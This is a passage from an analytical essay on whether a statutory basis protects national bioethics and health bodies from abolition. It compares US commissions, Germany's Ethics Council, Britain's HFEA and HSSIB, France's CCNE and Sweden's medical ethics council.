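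The even split between the parties cannot be the whole explanation. Congress copied it from the board that oversaw OTA, which also had twelve members divided equally by chamber and party, and OTA kept producing reports. Subjects close to abortion did not always lead to deadlock either. *Another Bioethics Commission?* (1993) points out that the National Commission studied fetal research, the President's Commission studied genetic screening, and both produced respected reports.

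A more likely explanation is that politicians stayed involved after the committee was set up. The two earlier commissions needed officials to appoint members and provide money, but could then deliberate largely on their own. The committee depended on a board of elected politicians who had to keep agreeing. The committee's own members might have worked together better than the board did. The board had chosen them to balance the two sides on abortion, but OTA reports that by the second meeting they seemed likely to divide along different lines on subjects such as genetics.

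### Would a permanent statute have helped?

Without an end date, the President's Commission would have continued after March 1983 unless Congress repealed its act or stopped funding it. Removing an end date would have done little for the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, which lacked a full membership and money, or for the advisory council of 1974, which already had no end date. The difficulty of repealing a statute makes a body harder to abolish, but the body can still be left without members or a budget.

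New Jersey had a similar experience. Its legislature created a permanent bioethics commission by law in 1985. A former staff member told OTA that three of the four legislators on the commission spent much of their time trying to disband it. The commission published six documents and contributed to state laws on the definition of death and on advance directives, in which people record their wishes about future treatment. It had no funding by 1993.

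OTA consulted members and observers of earlier bodies and found little support for a permanent general bioethics commission, partly because they feared that it would perpetuate itself and search for a purpose. OTA favoured a permanent board to review difficult research proposals, since these can arise at any time, and a fixed-term commission for broader subjects. It estimated that the board would cost $744,000 a year and the commission $1.92 million.

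Capron proposes a commission with no end date, arguing that new dilemmas keep arising and that an established body can build on its past successes. OTA offers some support for this view, reporting that both earlier commissions improved with experience and that a body which handles one subject well earns trust it can use on the next. A fixed term loses that trust, but it also spares Congress from having to close a commission that has run out of useful work. For a body whose subject might be unpopular for decades, losing the trust seems the greater drawback, because a later Congress may never create a replacement.

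In June 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) expected that any new federal ethics body would probably need an act of Congress, because President Clinton had just ordered departments to cut advisory committees that no statute required. Congress did not pass one, and in 1995 Clinton created the next general commission by executive order.

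## Germany's move from a chancellor's council to a statutory one

Germany allows a closer comparison than the American commissions do. In 2007 it replaced a council based on a cabinet decree with a statutory one that had almost the same size, budget and subject. The American commissions also differed in their tasks, hosts and periods, so it is hard to tell how much their legal form mattered.

### Schröder's council and its critics

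Chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat, set up the National Ethics Council in 2001. The government alone chose its 25 members, who came from science, medicine, law, religion, philosophy and the social sciences. They advised on ethical questions in the life sciences and provided a forum for public debate.

The council had a rival in parliament. In each of the two electoral terms before the 2005 election, the Bundestag appointed a commission of inquiry into the law and ethics of modern medicine, made up of members of parliament and outside experts. Each commission ended with its electoral term.

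On 23 June 2005, with an election approaching, Schröder extended the council's life by four years. Stafford's *German ethics council under fire* reports that several opposition Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) objected. They called the council superfluous, said it mainly promoted Schröder's views, and wanted bioethics debated in the Bundestag's commission.

The council lasted almost two years after its critics, the Christian Democrats, won the chancellorship in autumn 2005, although the American record suggests it would have ended when they took office. The Christian Democrats had to govern with Schröder's Social Democrats (SPD), and the council last met on 11 September 2007 (German Ethics Council, 2008). An executive-created body therefore outlived its founder's government, but not his party's time in office.

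### The 2007 act and the plans it defeated

The new government's research minister, the Christian Democrat Annette Schavan, proposed a statutory council. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2007) records the research committee's vote on the bill on 25 April 2007. The two governing parties and the liberal FDP, then in opposition, voted in favour. The Greens and one member of the Left Party voted against, while one Social Democrat and two Left members abstained.

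Schavan's main argument was that a council advising both parliament and government should have members chosen by both. Parliament had had no say in who sat on Schröder's council, and the Christian Democrats called the change an essential improvement. The government estimated that the new council would cost about €2 million a year, the same as the old one.

The opposition's objections were mostly about parliament's role. The Greens and the Left each proposed a permanent ethics committee of the Bundestag, with politicians and outside experts as members. The FDP wanted an advisory board of twenty members of parliament to work alongside the new council. The committee rejected all three plans.

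The governing parties proposed a weaker board instead. Their motion, *Einrichtung eines Parlamentarischen Beirats zu Fragen der Ethik insbesondere in den Lebenswissenschaften* (Bundestag, 2007), gave the board nine members of parliament, six of them from the coalition. The board would discuss the council's opinions and prepare parliamentary debate on them, but it could not hold hearings or make recommendations or decisions on the substance.

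The process left some resentment. In late 2006 the Bundestag's president invited all the parliamentary groups to a meeting, where they agreed on three changes to the bill. They planned to keep talking but did not, which the committee's chair publicly regretted. The Greens complained that the opposition had learned of the coalition's final agreement from the press.

Still, no party in the committee argued that Germany did not need a national bioethics body. Even the Left, which had wanted a different body, saw it as a good sign that the government's expert council would now have a basis in law. The act therefore began with wider support than the committee vote suggests.

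### What the act changed

| | National Ethics Council | German Ethics Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cabinet decree of 2001 | Act of July 2007 |
| Members | 25 | 26 |
| Who proposes members | Government | Half Bundestag, half government |
| End date | 2009, after one extension | None |
| Yearly cost | About €2 million | €1.695 million in 2009, €2 million in 2024 |
| Active | 2001 to September 2007 | Since April 2008 |

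The president of the Bundestag appoints the members for four years, and they can serve a second term. The text published by the German Ethics Council lets members resign but has no provision for dismissing them. By contrast, the US president could dismiss members of Bush's bioethics council at any time, and they lost their posts with a day's notice.

The act bars serving members of the federal and state parliaments and governments from the council, which separates those who give advice from those who decide. This also keeps the council's deliberations free of the kind of deadlock that stopped the US Congress's bioethics committee, though politicians still choose the council's members.

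The council elects its chair by secret ballot. The Bundestag's president sets up its secretariat, which answers to the chair on matters of substance. The Bundestag funds the council from its own budget, according to the council's annual report (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Jahresbericht 2024*, 2025). A minister who dislikes one of the council's opinions therefore controls neither its staff nor its funds, whereas the American presidential commissions depended on the health department for both.

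The Deutscher Ethikrat's budget has no protection against inflation. It was €1.695 million in 2009, according to the council's *Jahresbericht 2009*, and by 2024 it had grown by 18 per cent, much less than consumer prices had.

The committee also widened the council's subject. The bill had covered research and development "in the field of the life sciences", and the committee inserted "in particular" before this phrase. It then raised the number of members from 24 to 26 to bring in the extra expertise. The council has since used its wider subject to publish on climate justice and artificial intelligence. A permanent body with a narrower subject might have run short of useful work, which American observers saw as a danger of a permanent commission.

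### How much protection split appointment gives

In Germany the same parties usually control both parliament and government, so dividing appointments between the two is a limited check on the government. A chancellor needs the support of a majority in the Bundestag, and that majority also decides on the Bundestag's half of the council. The Greens objected in 2007 that the coalition's double majority would prevent a real diversity of views.

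The first appointments largely confirmed them. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, an association critical of genetic engineering, counted 23 members named by the two governing parties and one by each of the three opposition parties. The coalition thus filled all 13 of the government's seats and 10 of the Bundestag's 13. Its majority was unusually large, so a coalition with a smaller one would presumably have had to leave the opposition more seats.

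The Left politician Ilja Seifert was the only member of parliament to abstain when the Bundestag approved the list. In an interview with Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, he called the council a faulty design because the governing side picked nine-tenths of its members. The Giordano-Bruno-Stiftung, a secular humanist foundation, argues in *Das Versagen des Deutschen Ethikrates* that when politicians choose members, agreement with a party's preferences counts for more than expertise.

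Split appointment prevents deadlock over nominations, because each side proposes its own half of the members without needing the other's agreement. When a member leaves early, the side that proposed that member also proposes the replacement, who gets a full four-year term.

The timing of the terms may protect the council's independence more than the split does. The first members took office in April 2008, and most terms have since ended in the spring of 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024. Federal elections have fallen between these dates, so every new government since 2009 has inherited a council most of whose members had about two years or more left to serve. The act does not require this spacing, which is an accident of the founding date.

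The Bundestag's majority can also keep a party off the council. On 5 June 2024 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) nominated a doctor, Ronald Weikl (Bundestag, 2024). The Bundestag rejected him the next day, which left the council with 25 members instead of 26 (German Ethics Council, 2024). The AfD nominated another candidate, Silke Schröder, in June 2026 (Bundestag, 2026), but she was not on the council's list of members in July.

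The act requires a "pluralist spectrum of opinion" but does not guarantee any party a seat. Members of parliament may have had good reasons to reject a particular candidate. But one argument for involving the legislature in appointments is that it gives more politicians a stake in the body's survival, and the AfD, now the largest opposition party, has little stake in the survival of this council.

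### The record to 2026

Germany had no working council for seven months during the move to a statutory one. The act came into force on 1 August 2007 and the old council met for the last time in September, but the new one did not hold its first meeting until 11 April 2008.

The statutory council has survived several changes of coalition. The Christian Democrats governed with the FDP from 2009 and with the Social Democrats from 2013. A coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and the FDP took office in 2021, and the Christian Democrats returned with the Social Democrats in 2025. None of these governments seems to have tried to abolish the council, and no repeal bill appears to have come to a vote.

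The council has had critics, particularly since the pandemic. In 2024, one parliamentary group proposed a commission of inquiry that would have examined the roles of the council, the Constitutional Court and the national public health institute, according to the Bundestag's *Antrag auf Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission Coronavirus beraten*. This fell far short of a proposal to close the council.

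Late appointments caused the most serious interruption. Twenty members' terms ended in late April 2024, and only four members remained, because they had joined at different times. The Bundestag did not choose its candidates until June. The government had still not chosen its own by 25 September, when the four remaining members issued a press release telling it to end its "waiting game" (German Ethics Council, 2024). The head of the council's office said that this had never happened before.

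The Bundestag's president appointed 21 members with effect from 10 October, and the council met in mid-November, six and a half months after the old terms had ended. The act does not require the president to appoint both halves of the council together, but the Bundestag's nominees waited for the government's. In its annual report, the council blames both sides for the delay without giving a reason for it, though the governing coalition was close to collapse at the time and broke up in November.

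The council continued some of its work. Its secretariat and budget remained in place, and current and former members held an annual conference on loneliness and an online event on AI and elections in June. In October it published a paper by the previous members on ideas of normality. But with only four of its 26 members in place, the council could not do all its usual work, and it could not start a new opinion until the others arrived.

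The act made the gap possible because it sets no deadline for proposing members and does not let members stay on until their successors arrive. Many public bodies avoid such gaps by letting members stay on, a rule that would have kept the old council working through the summer.

Smaller delays have continued under the government that took office in 2025. One of the government's appointees left in March 2025, and her successor did not start until April 2026. The Deutscher Ethikrat's July newsletter, *Infobrief* (2026), lists 23 members. Two had finished their terms in June and had no successors yet.

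The new members chose long-term care and neurotechnology as their first subjects in January 2025, after debating five proposals in public. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the Bundestag's president, Julia Klöckner, then asked for advice on young people and social media. In June 2026 the council advised against a general social media ban for children, its first opinion since March 2024. The late appointments explain only part of this 27-month gap, since new members also have to choose subjects and deliberate, which took over a year for the opinion on climate justice.

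The Bundestag still uses the council. In March 2026, council members briefed members of parliament on whether people should count as organ donors unless they object, and presented arguments on both sides. Requests and briefings are evidence that the council has access to politicians, but not that it influences their decisions.

### The parliamentary board that lapsed

The nine-member parliamentary board lasted a much shorter time. The Bundestag created it by resolution rather than statute on 26 April 2007, when it also passed the act. The board began work in April 2008 and studied subjects such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In June 2009 its members unanimously adopted a final report on their work, the Bundestag's *Bericht über die Arbeit des Ethikbeirats* (2009). The board ended with the electoral term that year.

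A motion by 241 opposition members asked the Bundestag in May 2010 to set the board up again. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk calls it the largest group motion in the history of the Federal Republic. It proposed eighteen members and the powers the first board had lacked, including the right to hold hearings and make recommendations. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2011) records that the research committee recommended rejecting the motion, with the governing Christian Democrats and FDP outvoting the Social Democrats, Greens and Left. The board does not appear to have returned.

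Several parties changed their position when they moved between government and opposition. The FDP proposed its own, larger board in 2006 but voted against reviving one when it was in government. While in government, the Social Democrats accepted a board that could not hold hearings, but they asked for that power once they were in opposition. In 2005 the Christian Democrats wanted parliament to lead on bioethics, but they lost interest after taking the chancellorship. Parties seem to value a parliamentary ethics body more in opposition than in government, which is a problem for any body that each new majority has to re-create.

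### Did the statute keep the council alive?

The board and the council are the closest thing in the German record to a controlled comparison, because the same coalition created both at the same time and for the same field. After the 2009 election, the new majority let the board lapse, which required no action. The council survived, and ending it would have required repealing the statute.

The comparison is still imperfect. The board had few powers, and a government could think it unnecessary because the council already gave advice. The board would also have been part of parliament's internal organization, which each new Bundestag decides for itself. Governments may also have valued the council more.

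The wider before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence that the statute protected the council. By 2007 both large parties wanted a national ethics council, and they might well have kept one going by decree. The old council had already survived a change of chancellor without a statute. Germany's history since then would look the same whether the statute protected the council or merely reflected existing support for it.

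The act has not faced a serious political test. An ordinary majority in the Bundestag could repeal it, but every coalition since 2007 has included at least two of the three parties that supported it in committee. The Greens, who had opposed it, joined a government in 2021 and left it unchanged. However, they were never hostile to ethics advice and had wanted parliament to have a larger role in it. The AfD has never belonged to a federal government.

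The statute has more clearly protected the council against neglect. Schröder's extension would have run out in 2009, an election year, and a council on four-year renewals would have needed new decisions from successive governments. The government of 2024 was more than five months late in naming its half of the members. If the government had been as slow to renew a decree, the council could have lost its legal existence, staff and budget. Under the act, it only had to suspend its meetings until the members were in place.

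But a government that wanted to silence the council could also refuse to propose members, which would not require a vote in parliament.

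## How licensing duties protected Britain's fertility regulator

Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. If the HFEA stopped renewing licences, Britain's fertility clinics would have to stop work. By contrast, when the German government was late in naming members of its Ethics Council in 2024, the council published less, but nobody outside it had to stop work. Between 2004 and 2013, ministers twice planned to end the HFEA as a separate body, and then asked a reviewer to consider the idea again. The HFEA survived each time, but only partly because of its licensing duties.

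### What clinics and patients need from it

The HFEA licenses IVF, embryo research, donor insemination and the storage of eggs, sperm and embryos. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) lists 136 active clinics and research centres, which the authority oversaw with 88 staff. In the year to March 2026, the authority carried out 92 inspections and processed 50 licence renewals. It also approved embryo testing for 84 more inherited conditions.

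The HFEA writes the code of practice for clinics and keeps a register of donors, treatments and the children born from them. Donor-conceived people have a legal right to information from the register, and can ask for it decades after the treatment. In one year the HFEA dealt with 1,698 requests from these people, from parents and from donors. Somebody will have to keep the register for as long as people born from donated eggs and sperm are alive, whereas the American National Commission of the 1970s could close once it had worked through the subjects Congress had given it.

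Clinics pay for most of the HFEA's work. In April 2026 the HFEA (2026) told them that its fee was rising from £100 to £115 for each IVF treatment and from £40 to £45 for each donor insemination. It said that fees provide around 95 per cent of its funding. The annual report gives a lower figure for 2025–26, about 85 per cent including bank interest, with a government grant making up the rest. The gap seems to come from the unusual expense of replacing old computer systems. This took about £740,000 of the grant, which rose from £410,000 to £1.135 million that year.

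Because clinics pay it fees, the HFEA depends much less on yearly grants than the bioethics committee that the US Congress left without a proper budget in the late 1980s. But relying on fees is also risky, because the income rises and falls with the number of treatments. In 2025–26 clinics carried out fewer treatments, and the authority's operating income fell from £7 million to £6.8 million while its operating costs rose by 20 per cent. It delayed recruitment and asked the health department to cover the shortfall. It is now redesigning its fees, and both the department and the Treasury will have to approve the changes.

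### The merger plan of 2007

In 2004 the Labour government reviewed the health department's arm's length bodies to reduce their number. One result was a 2007 draft bill that would have merged the HFEA with the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the storage and use of human tissue for purposes such as post-mortem examinations, transplants and museum displays. The two seemed well suited to a merger because both were small and specialised, and both licensed work with human material that many people find troubling.

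A committee of both houses of Parliament examined the draft bill and strongly criticised the merger (McCracken, 2013, *Review of the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority and the Human Tissue Authority*). The government dropped the merger but went ahead with new embryo legislation, and the 2008 act left the HFEA as a separate authority.

Under this plan, the merged regulator would have taken over licensing when the HFEA was abolished. Ministers wanted fewer public bodies and were not in dispute with the authority over embryo research, so they could drop the plan fairly easily once a parliamentary committee opposed it.

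### The plan to abolish it by 2015

The Conservative and Liberal Democrat coalition that took office in May 2010 had also promised to cut the number of health bodies. In July it announced it would keep the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority for the time being, but transfer their functions to other bodies by 2015.

Two years later the health department consulted on how to do this. The Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013) describes ministers' preferred option. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates hospitals and social care in England, would take over the tissue authority's work and the regulation of fertility clinics. The new Health Research Authority, which was meant to simplify the approval of medical research, would regulate embryo research. Both older regulators would then close. Another option was to keep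 both and look for savings.

Every option in the consultation would have kept the safeguards in the embryo acts in force. If the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) had closed, clinics would still have needed a licence, but from the Care Quality Commission (CQC). The licensing duty therefore did not guarantee the HFEA's survival, but ministers could not close it without finding another body to do its work. The consultation became an argument about whether the CQC was fit to do that work.

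The Public Bodies Act 2011 came out of the same drive to cut public bodies and created a shorter procedure for abolishing the bodies it lists. But the Act requires consultation, which still gives a body's defenders time to organise.

The department sent its proposals to about 350 organisations and individuals and received 109 replies. Three-quarters opposed the transfer and 8 per cent supported it. Over half of all respondents feared that a transfer would destroy the expertise the two regulators had built up. Almost half thought that the CQC was poorly placed to take on the work or would neglect it among its many other duties. Although they might be expected to disagree about embryos, the British Medical Association, the Wellcome Trust, which funds medical research, and the Church of England all opposed the transfer.

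The replies were a poor measure of public opinion. Only 11 came from individuals, the two threatened regulators were among the respondents, and 40 replies dealt only with the tissue authority. The department said it had weighed the arguments and not just counted the replies.

In its reply, the British Fertility Society, which represents many of the doctors, nurses and scientists who work in fertility clinics, supported the transfer. It saw "no compelling reasons to continue to regulate IVF as a distinct category of treatment", since IVF had become ordinary medicine, and it thought that the HFEA and the CQC overlapped. Licence holders cannot work without a licence, but they may still not defend the body that issues it, because they have to deal with its inspections and paperwork and another body could license them instead.

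Half the respondents commented on the department's estimate of costs and benefits. Most of them thought that the expected savings did not justify the risks and that the department had given too little attention to the cost of the move.

In January 2013 the department decided not to go ahead with the transfer "at this time". It ordered an independent review of how both regulators worked and told the reviewer to seriously consider merging them, an idea Parliament's committee had criticised in 2007.

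The plan never reached a vote in either house. Ministers dropped it after hearing from doctors, researchers and regulators, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Parliament would have blocked it.

### McCracken's case against a merger

Justin McCracken, then chief executive of the Health Protection Agency, conducted the review and took evidence from January to April 2013. Some of the people he heard from saw a merger as a clear way to cut costs, but most thought its modest benefits did not justify the risk. Several were surprised that the government had returned to the idea so soon.

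McCracken found that the two authorities had little to do with each other. The HFEA dealt mainly with the CQC and the Health Research Authority, while the tissue authority dealt mainly with the medicines regulator and a pathology laboratory accreditor. Merging them would have joined two bodies whose main coordination problems were with other organisations.

McCracken recommended that the two regulators share only their finance and support staff, under one director. This would save an estimated £2.8 million between them over ten years. He expected another £1 million or so from a review of the data that clinics had to send to the HFEA. Clinics and researchers cared more about the cost of complying with the rules than about the regulators' own budgets, and McCracken thought the HFEA could reduce this cost without any change in the law. He expected his proposals to bring considerably more benefit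 than the direct savings the department had hoped to make from the transfer.

This removed most of the reason for abolition, because the government could have the savings and keep the body. The estimates deserve some caution, since the two authorities helped supply the figures for McCracken's analysis of a merger, and neither wanted to merge. But the department had its own reasons to look for larger savings, and it did not dispute his estimates.

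The Department of Health's *Response to the review of the HFEA and HTA* (July 2013) accepted all 18 of McCracken's recommendations. The HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority would remain separate statutory bodies but share a finance director by April 2014. The department gave three reasons for keeping them apart: public confidence in the regulation of sensitive work, the small overlap between the two, and the need to preserve their expertise.

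### Why the work kept the body alive

All of these plans would have kept fertility treatment regulated by moving the HFEA's work to another regulator. The move would have required retraining inspectors, handing over a confidential register and persuading people that the new regulator was competent. An advisory body can close without any of this, and after 2010 ministers closed or absorbed most of Britain's arm's length advisory bodies.

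The American Ethics Advisory Board shows that a duty to give permission is not enough, since it lay dormant while officials who disliked IVF research were content to see the research stall. British ministers had no such wish. If the HFEA had stopped working, the damage would have fallen on tens of thousands of patients a year, and no government of either party wanted to explain to them why their treatment had stopped. Licensing protects a body when the government wants the licensed activity to continue, so a government that wanted to end embryo research might well find an idle HFEA convenient. (Whether anything about digital minds could be licensed in this way is a separate problem.)

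Parliament may have been another obstacle. A bill that amends the embryo acts lets members propose changes to the rules on embryo research, and ministers who only want to save money may prefer to avoid that debate. This concern cannot explain the retreat of 2007, when the government was rewriting the embryo law anyway. It may have mattered more after 2010, but the department did not mention it among its reasons for keeping the HFEA.

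Governments have been slow to reopen the law since. In the HFEA's latest annual report, its chief executive, Peter Thompson, complains that the legislation has not kept pace with science and medicine. Some fertility services have moved online, for example, while the authority's powers were designed for clinics. Ministers made no progress on reform in 2025–26. The shortage of parliamentary time helps to protect a statutory body from abolition, but it can also leave the body with outdated powers.

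Labour in 2004 and the coalition in 2010 both tried to end the HFEA to simplify administration, not to silence a regulator whose decisions they disliked. Both backed down when experts told them that the change would gain little. A government with a moral objection to the HFEA's work would care much less about losing expertise or saving £280,000 a year. The British record therefore shows that licensing protects a body well against cost-cutting, but not how well it would protect the HFEA from a government that opposed its work.

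### What ministers still control

In July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), as the health department is now called, published a new framework agreement with the HFEA for the years to 2029 (DHSC, 2026). The agreement describes how the two bodies will work together under the 1990 act, but it creates no legal powers. They must update it by May 2029.

The health secretary appoints every member of the HFEA, including the chair and deputy chair, decides its funding and approves its plans. The members choose the chief executive, but the health secretary has to agree. One minister can in time replace the whole membership, whereas in Germany the Bundestag proposes half the members of the Ethics Council. The current members' terms are running out, and the HFEA's *Business Plan 2026-27* includes helping the health department to recruit a new chair and members.

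The 1990 act limits whom the minister can choose. The chair and deputy chair may not be doctors, or people who have worked with embryos or funded research on them. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must have such a background. A minister therefore cannot give the fertility profession a majority on the authority or exclude it. But these rules would not stop a minister from choosing people who all held the same moral view of embryo research.

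The agreement gives the department a general right to see the HFEA's records, but not the register of fertility treatment. This keeps some of the most sensitive information in British medicine from ministers, and a government that wanted to move the register would have to promise patients the same protection elsewhere.

Under the agreement, if the HFEA closed, its assets and liabilities would pass to a successor, or to the department if there were none. Ministers can also decide when to review the authority as part of a wider programme of public body reviews. There is no sign that they plan to close it. DHSC did not set a date for the review, and the HFEA says the department has agreed its funding in principle for the next three financial years.

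### Statutory bodies in the 2026 Health Bill

The Health Bill now before Parliament is a more recent test of how far a statute protects a health body. It would abolish NHS England, the statutory body that runs the health service in England, and merge it into the Department of Health and Social Care. The bill would also give the health secretary new powers to direct local health organisations, according to the Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* (2026).

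As first drafted, the bill would also have abolished the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). HSSIB investigates accidents and other patient safety failures without assigning blame, and the law protects what people tell its investigators. It began in 2017 as a branch of another health organisation. A 2022 act made it a statutory body, which started work in 2023. Less than three years later, the government proposed giving its functions to the CQC.

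The proposal came from a patient safety review that the physician Penny Dash completed in July 2025. She found too many organisations doing similar work, and too many recommendations that led to no tangible improvement. DHSC's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet from May, argued that recommendations would carry more weight if they came from the regulator of the whole sector. In July a minister told a Commons committee that HSSIB had been isolated, and that patients could already give feedback through more than 70 kinds of channels. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* reproduces the debate.

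HSSIB's opponents could not abolish it quietly because the government needed to change primary legislation, as the UK government's *Health Bill* impact assessment acknowledges. Ministers could presumably have moved the branch that preceded it by an administrative decision. HSSIB's statute gave its defenders fifteen months between Dash's report and the final decision, which they used to raise objections. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), safety managers in the health service warned that staff would speak less openly to investigators who worked for the regulator, and doubted that the legal protection for such conversations would last. An academic, a member of parliament and a cross-party parliamentary group raised similar concerns.

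HSSIB (2026) was more restrained. Its May statement focused on keeping its investigators separate from the regulators after the investigators' move to the CQC. As with the HFEA in 2012, much of the defence came from outsiders who valued the threatened body's work.

The government dropped the plan in October 2026, while the bill was in the House of Lords. DHSC updated its fact sheet on 22 October to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status in legislation. Within a week the health secretary, Yvette Cooper, had also abandoned a plan to abolish Healthwatch England, which represents patients. Patient Safety Learning's *Yvette Cooper drops plans to abolish Healthwatch after outcry* (2026) reports that MPs across the political spectrum had objected.

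A change of health secretary may have helped. The cross-party group had addressed its appeal over HSSIB to Wes Streeting, and a new minister can drop a predecessor's idea without much embarrassment. The need for a bill kept the decision open long enough for a different minister to make it, though it did not prevent abolition by itself.

NHS England has had no such reprieve. The bill was at committee stage in the Lords in late October, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026), and abolishing NHS England was still one of its main aims. NHS England is a statutory body whose work is far more essential than HSSIB's or the HFEA's, yet this has not made it safe from abolition.

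| Plan | Who would have taken over the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HFEA, 2007 | A merged regulator of tissue and embryos | Dropped after a parliamentary committee criticised it |
| HFEA, 2010–2013 | CQC and Health Research Authority | Dropped after consultation |
| HSSIB, 2025–2026 | CQC | Dropped while the bill was in the Lords |
| NHS England, 2026 | DHSC | Still in the bill in October 2026 |

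The choice of successor seems to matter a lot. In 2012 many respondents doubted that the CQC could do the HFEA's work. In 2026 DHSC itself promised not to transfer HSSIB's functions until it was satisfied that the CQC had improved, which was close to admitting that the CQC was not ready. Ministers are unlikely to express similar doubts about their own department, which is to absorb NHS England.

The government's motive differs too. With the HFEA and HSSIB, ministers hoped for a simpler system and could achieve part of that by other means. With NHS England, they want to control the health service themselves, which they cannot do while leaving the body as it is. A government with that aim and a Commons majority can normally repeal a statute if it is willing to spend the time.

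## Executive bodies that lasted and statutory bodies that were abolished

A statute cannot stop a determined majority from closing a body, as the British government's plan to abolish NHS England illustrates. Some ethics bodies have also lasted for decades on little more than a government decision. Neither fits the claim that statutory bodies survive changes of government and executive-created ones do not.

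| Body | Legal basis | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| National Consultative Ethics Committee, France | Decree of 1983, statute since 1994 | Still working |
| National Council on Medical Ethics, Sweden | Government decision of 1985 | Still working |
| Assisted Human Reproduction Canada | Act of 2004 | Closed in 2012 |
| Bioethics Council, New Zealand | Cabinet decision of 2002 | Closed in 2009 |
| National Ethics Advisory Committee, New Zealand | Act of 2000, replaced in 2022 | Still working |
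| Māori Health Authority, New Zealand | Act of 2022 | Closed in 2024 |

The act that created the Māori Health Authority also governs New Zealand's national ethics committee. A later government abolished the authority, which was not an ethics body, but kept the committee.

### France's committee began with a decree

President François Mitterrand created the French committee, known by its French initials CCNE, by decree on 23 February 1983, a year after the birth of the first French baby conceived by IVF. The decree made it responsible for giving opinions on the moral problems raised by research in biology, medicine and health (CCNE, 2023). The committee has no decision-making power. It answers requests from the president, ministers and major public institutions, and can also choose its own subjects.

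Parliament wrote the committee into law on 29 July 1994, in an act that mainly concerned organ and tissue donation, assisted reproduction and prenatal diagnosis (title given by Vie publique, the French government's information service). By then the committee had worked without a statute for eleven years and five months, longer than any of the American presidential commissions lasted. The 1983 decree is no longer in force. The public health code sets out the committee's task, according to *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2002), a legal note from AP-HP, the Paris public hospitals.

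The French committee has outlasted several presidents, and Capron cites it as a body that has functioned well under many administrations and risen above politics. But it depended on a decree only under its founder, Mitterrand, who was president from 1981 to May 1995. Parliament gave it a statute ten months before he was succeeded by Jacques Chirac, who came from the other side of politics.

The committee did survive changes of government in those years. The right won the parliamentary elections of 1986 and 1993, and each time governed for about two years with Mitterrand still president. Neither government closed the committee, and the right-wing majority elected in 1993 passed the act that gave it a statutory basis. However, a prime minister who wanted to repeal a decree signed by Mitterrand would probably have needed Mitterrand's signature. The committee is therefore weaker evidence that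 executive-created bodies last than its founding date suggests.

Didier Sicard, who chaired the committee from 1999 to 2007, thinks it probably earned its statute through the quality of its work. In Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pionnière, la France reste fidèle à ses principes*, he adds that the bioethics laws drew heavily on its opinions. As a former chair, he is not a neutral judge. But if he is right, the statute was a result of the committee's success, and simply counting long-lived statutory bodies would overstate the law's effect, because the committee's reputation came first.

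New presidents can also influence the committee without closing it. The head of state names the chair, who serves a renewable two-year term and works with 45 members, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le CCNE, quadra ambitieux*. Capron reports that successive presidents have filled seats as terms ended or members left. An incoming president inherits a committee that somebody else chose, but can expect to appoint a chair within two years.

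Parliament has since given the committee regular work. France revises its bioethics law every five to seven years, and since 2011 the committee has had to organise a national public debate before each revision. It ran the first in 2018, ahead of the law passed in 2021. That law requires it to lead a public debate every year and extends its remit to the health effects of progress in any other area of knowledge. Since December 2019 the committee has also hosted a pilot committee on digital ethics (CCNE, 2022).

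These duties protect the committee slightly, in the same way that licensing protects Britain's HFEA. A government that closed the committee would have to find somebody else to run the debates or change the procedure for revising the law. The statute also exempts the committee from France's five-year limit on advisory commissions created by decree.

### Sweden has never needed a statute

Sweden's National Council on Medical Ethics, known as Smer, is a better counterexample. The Swedish government created it on 14 March 1985, in response to parliament's request that it promptly consider how to arrange a continuing exchange of views on medical research and treatment that might threaten human dignity or personal integrity. *Uppdrag att genomföra en analys av Statens medicinsk-etiska råd* (Regeringen, 2017), a government order for a review of the council, describes these origins.

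Sweden's council has lasted more than 41 years and survived all five transfers of power between left and right from 1991 to 2022. Parliament's request for the council gave it some support beyond the cabinet from the start, but abolishing it did not require a vote in parliament. This fits the suspicion that statutory bodies last mainly because they had public support when they began, since parliament's support has so far been enough to sustain the council without legal protection.

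The council's members have little formal protection either. The government appoints them, and Lund University's *New expert in the Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics* describes one appointment that began in January 2025 and runs "until further notice", but no later than January 2028. A government that disliked the council could presumably let such appointments expire or end them sooner.

In November 2017 the government ordered the review, which could have been an opportunity to close the council. It asked the agency that evaluates Swedish public administration to examine how well the council did its job, how its work related to that of other public bodies, and how others used its reports. If the agency saw a need for change, it was to set out options for the council's task and organisation. But the government wrote in the order that the need for analysis of medical ethics was still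 great, because new technology was arriving ever faster.

The council also had support in the opposition. Finn Bengtsson, a member of the Moderates, the main centre-right party, asked for ways to strengthen the council's resources in *Stärk Statens medicinsk-etiska råd*, a motion from the same parliamentary session. The Social Democrats led the government at the time. The motion suggests that support for the council crossed party lines, though one member's motion doesn't establish what his party wanted.

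The council survived the review. On 31 August 2026, in Smer's *Remissvar Ett smittskydd för framtiden (SOU 2026:25)* (2026), it told the health ministry that it supported most of the proposals for a new law on infectious diseases, including an end to the legal duty of people with HIV to tell their sexual partners. Two members dissented in an appendix longer than the opinion itself, one from the part on HIV and the other, Per Landgren, from the whole opinion. Landgren argued that the council had given much more weight to the autonomy of the infected person than to that of the partner at risk.

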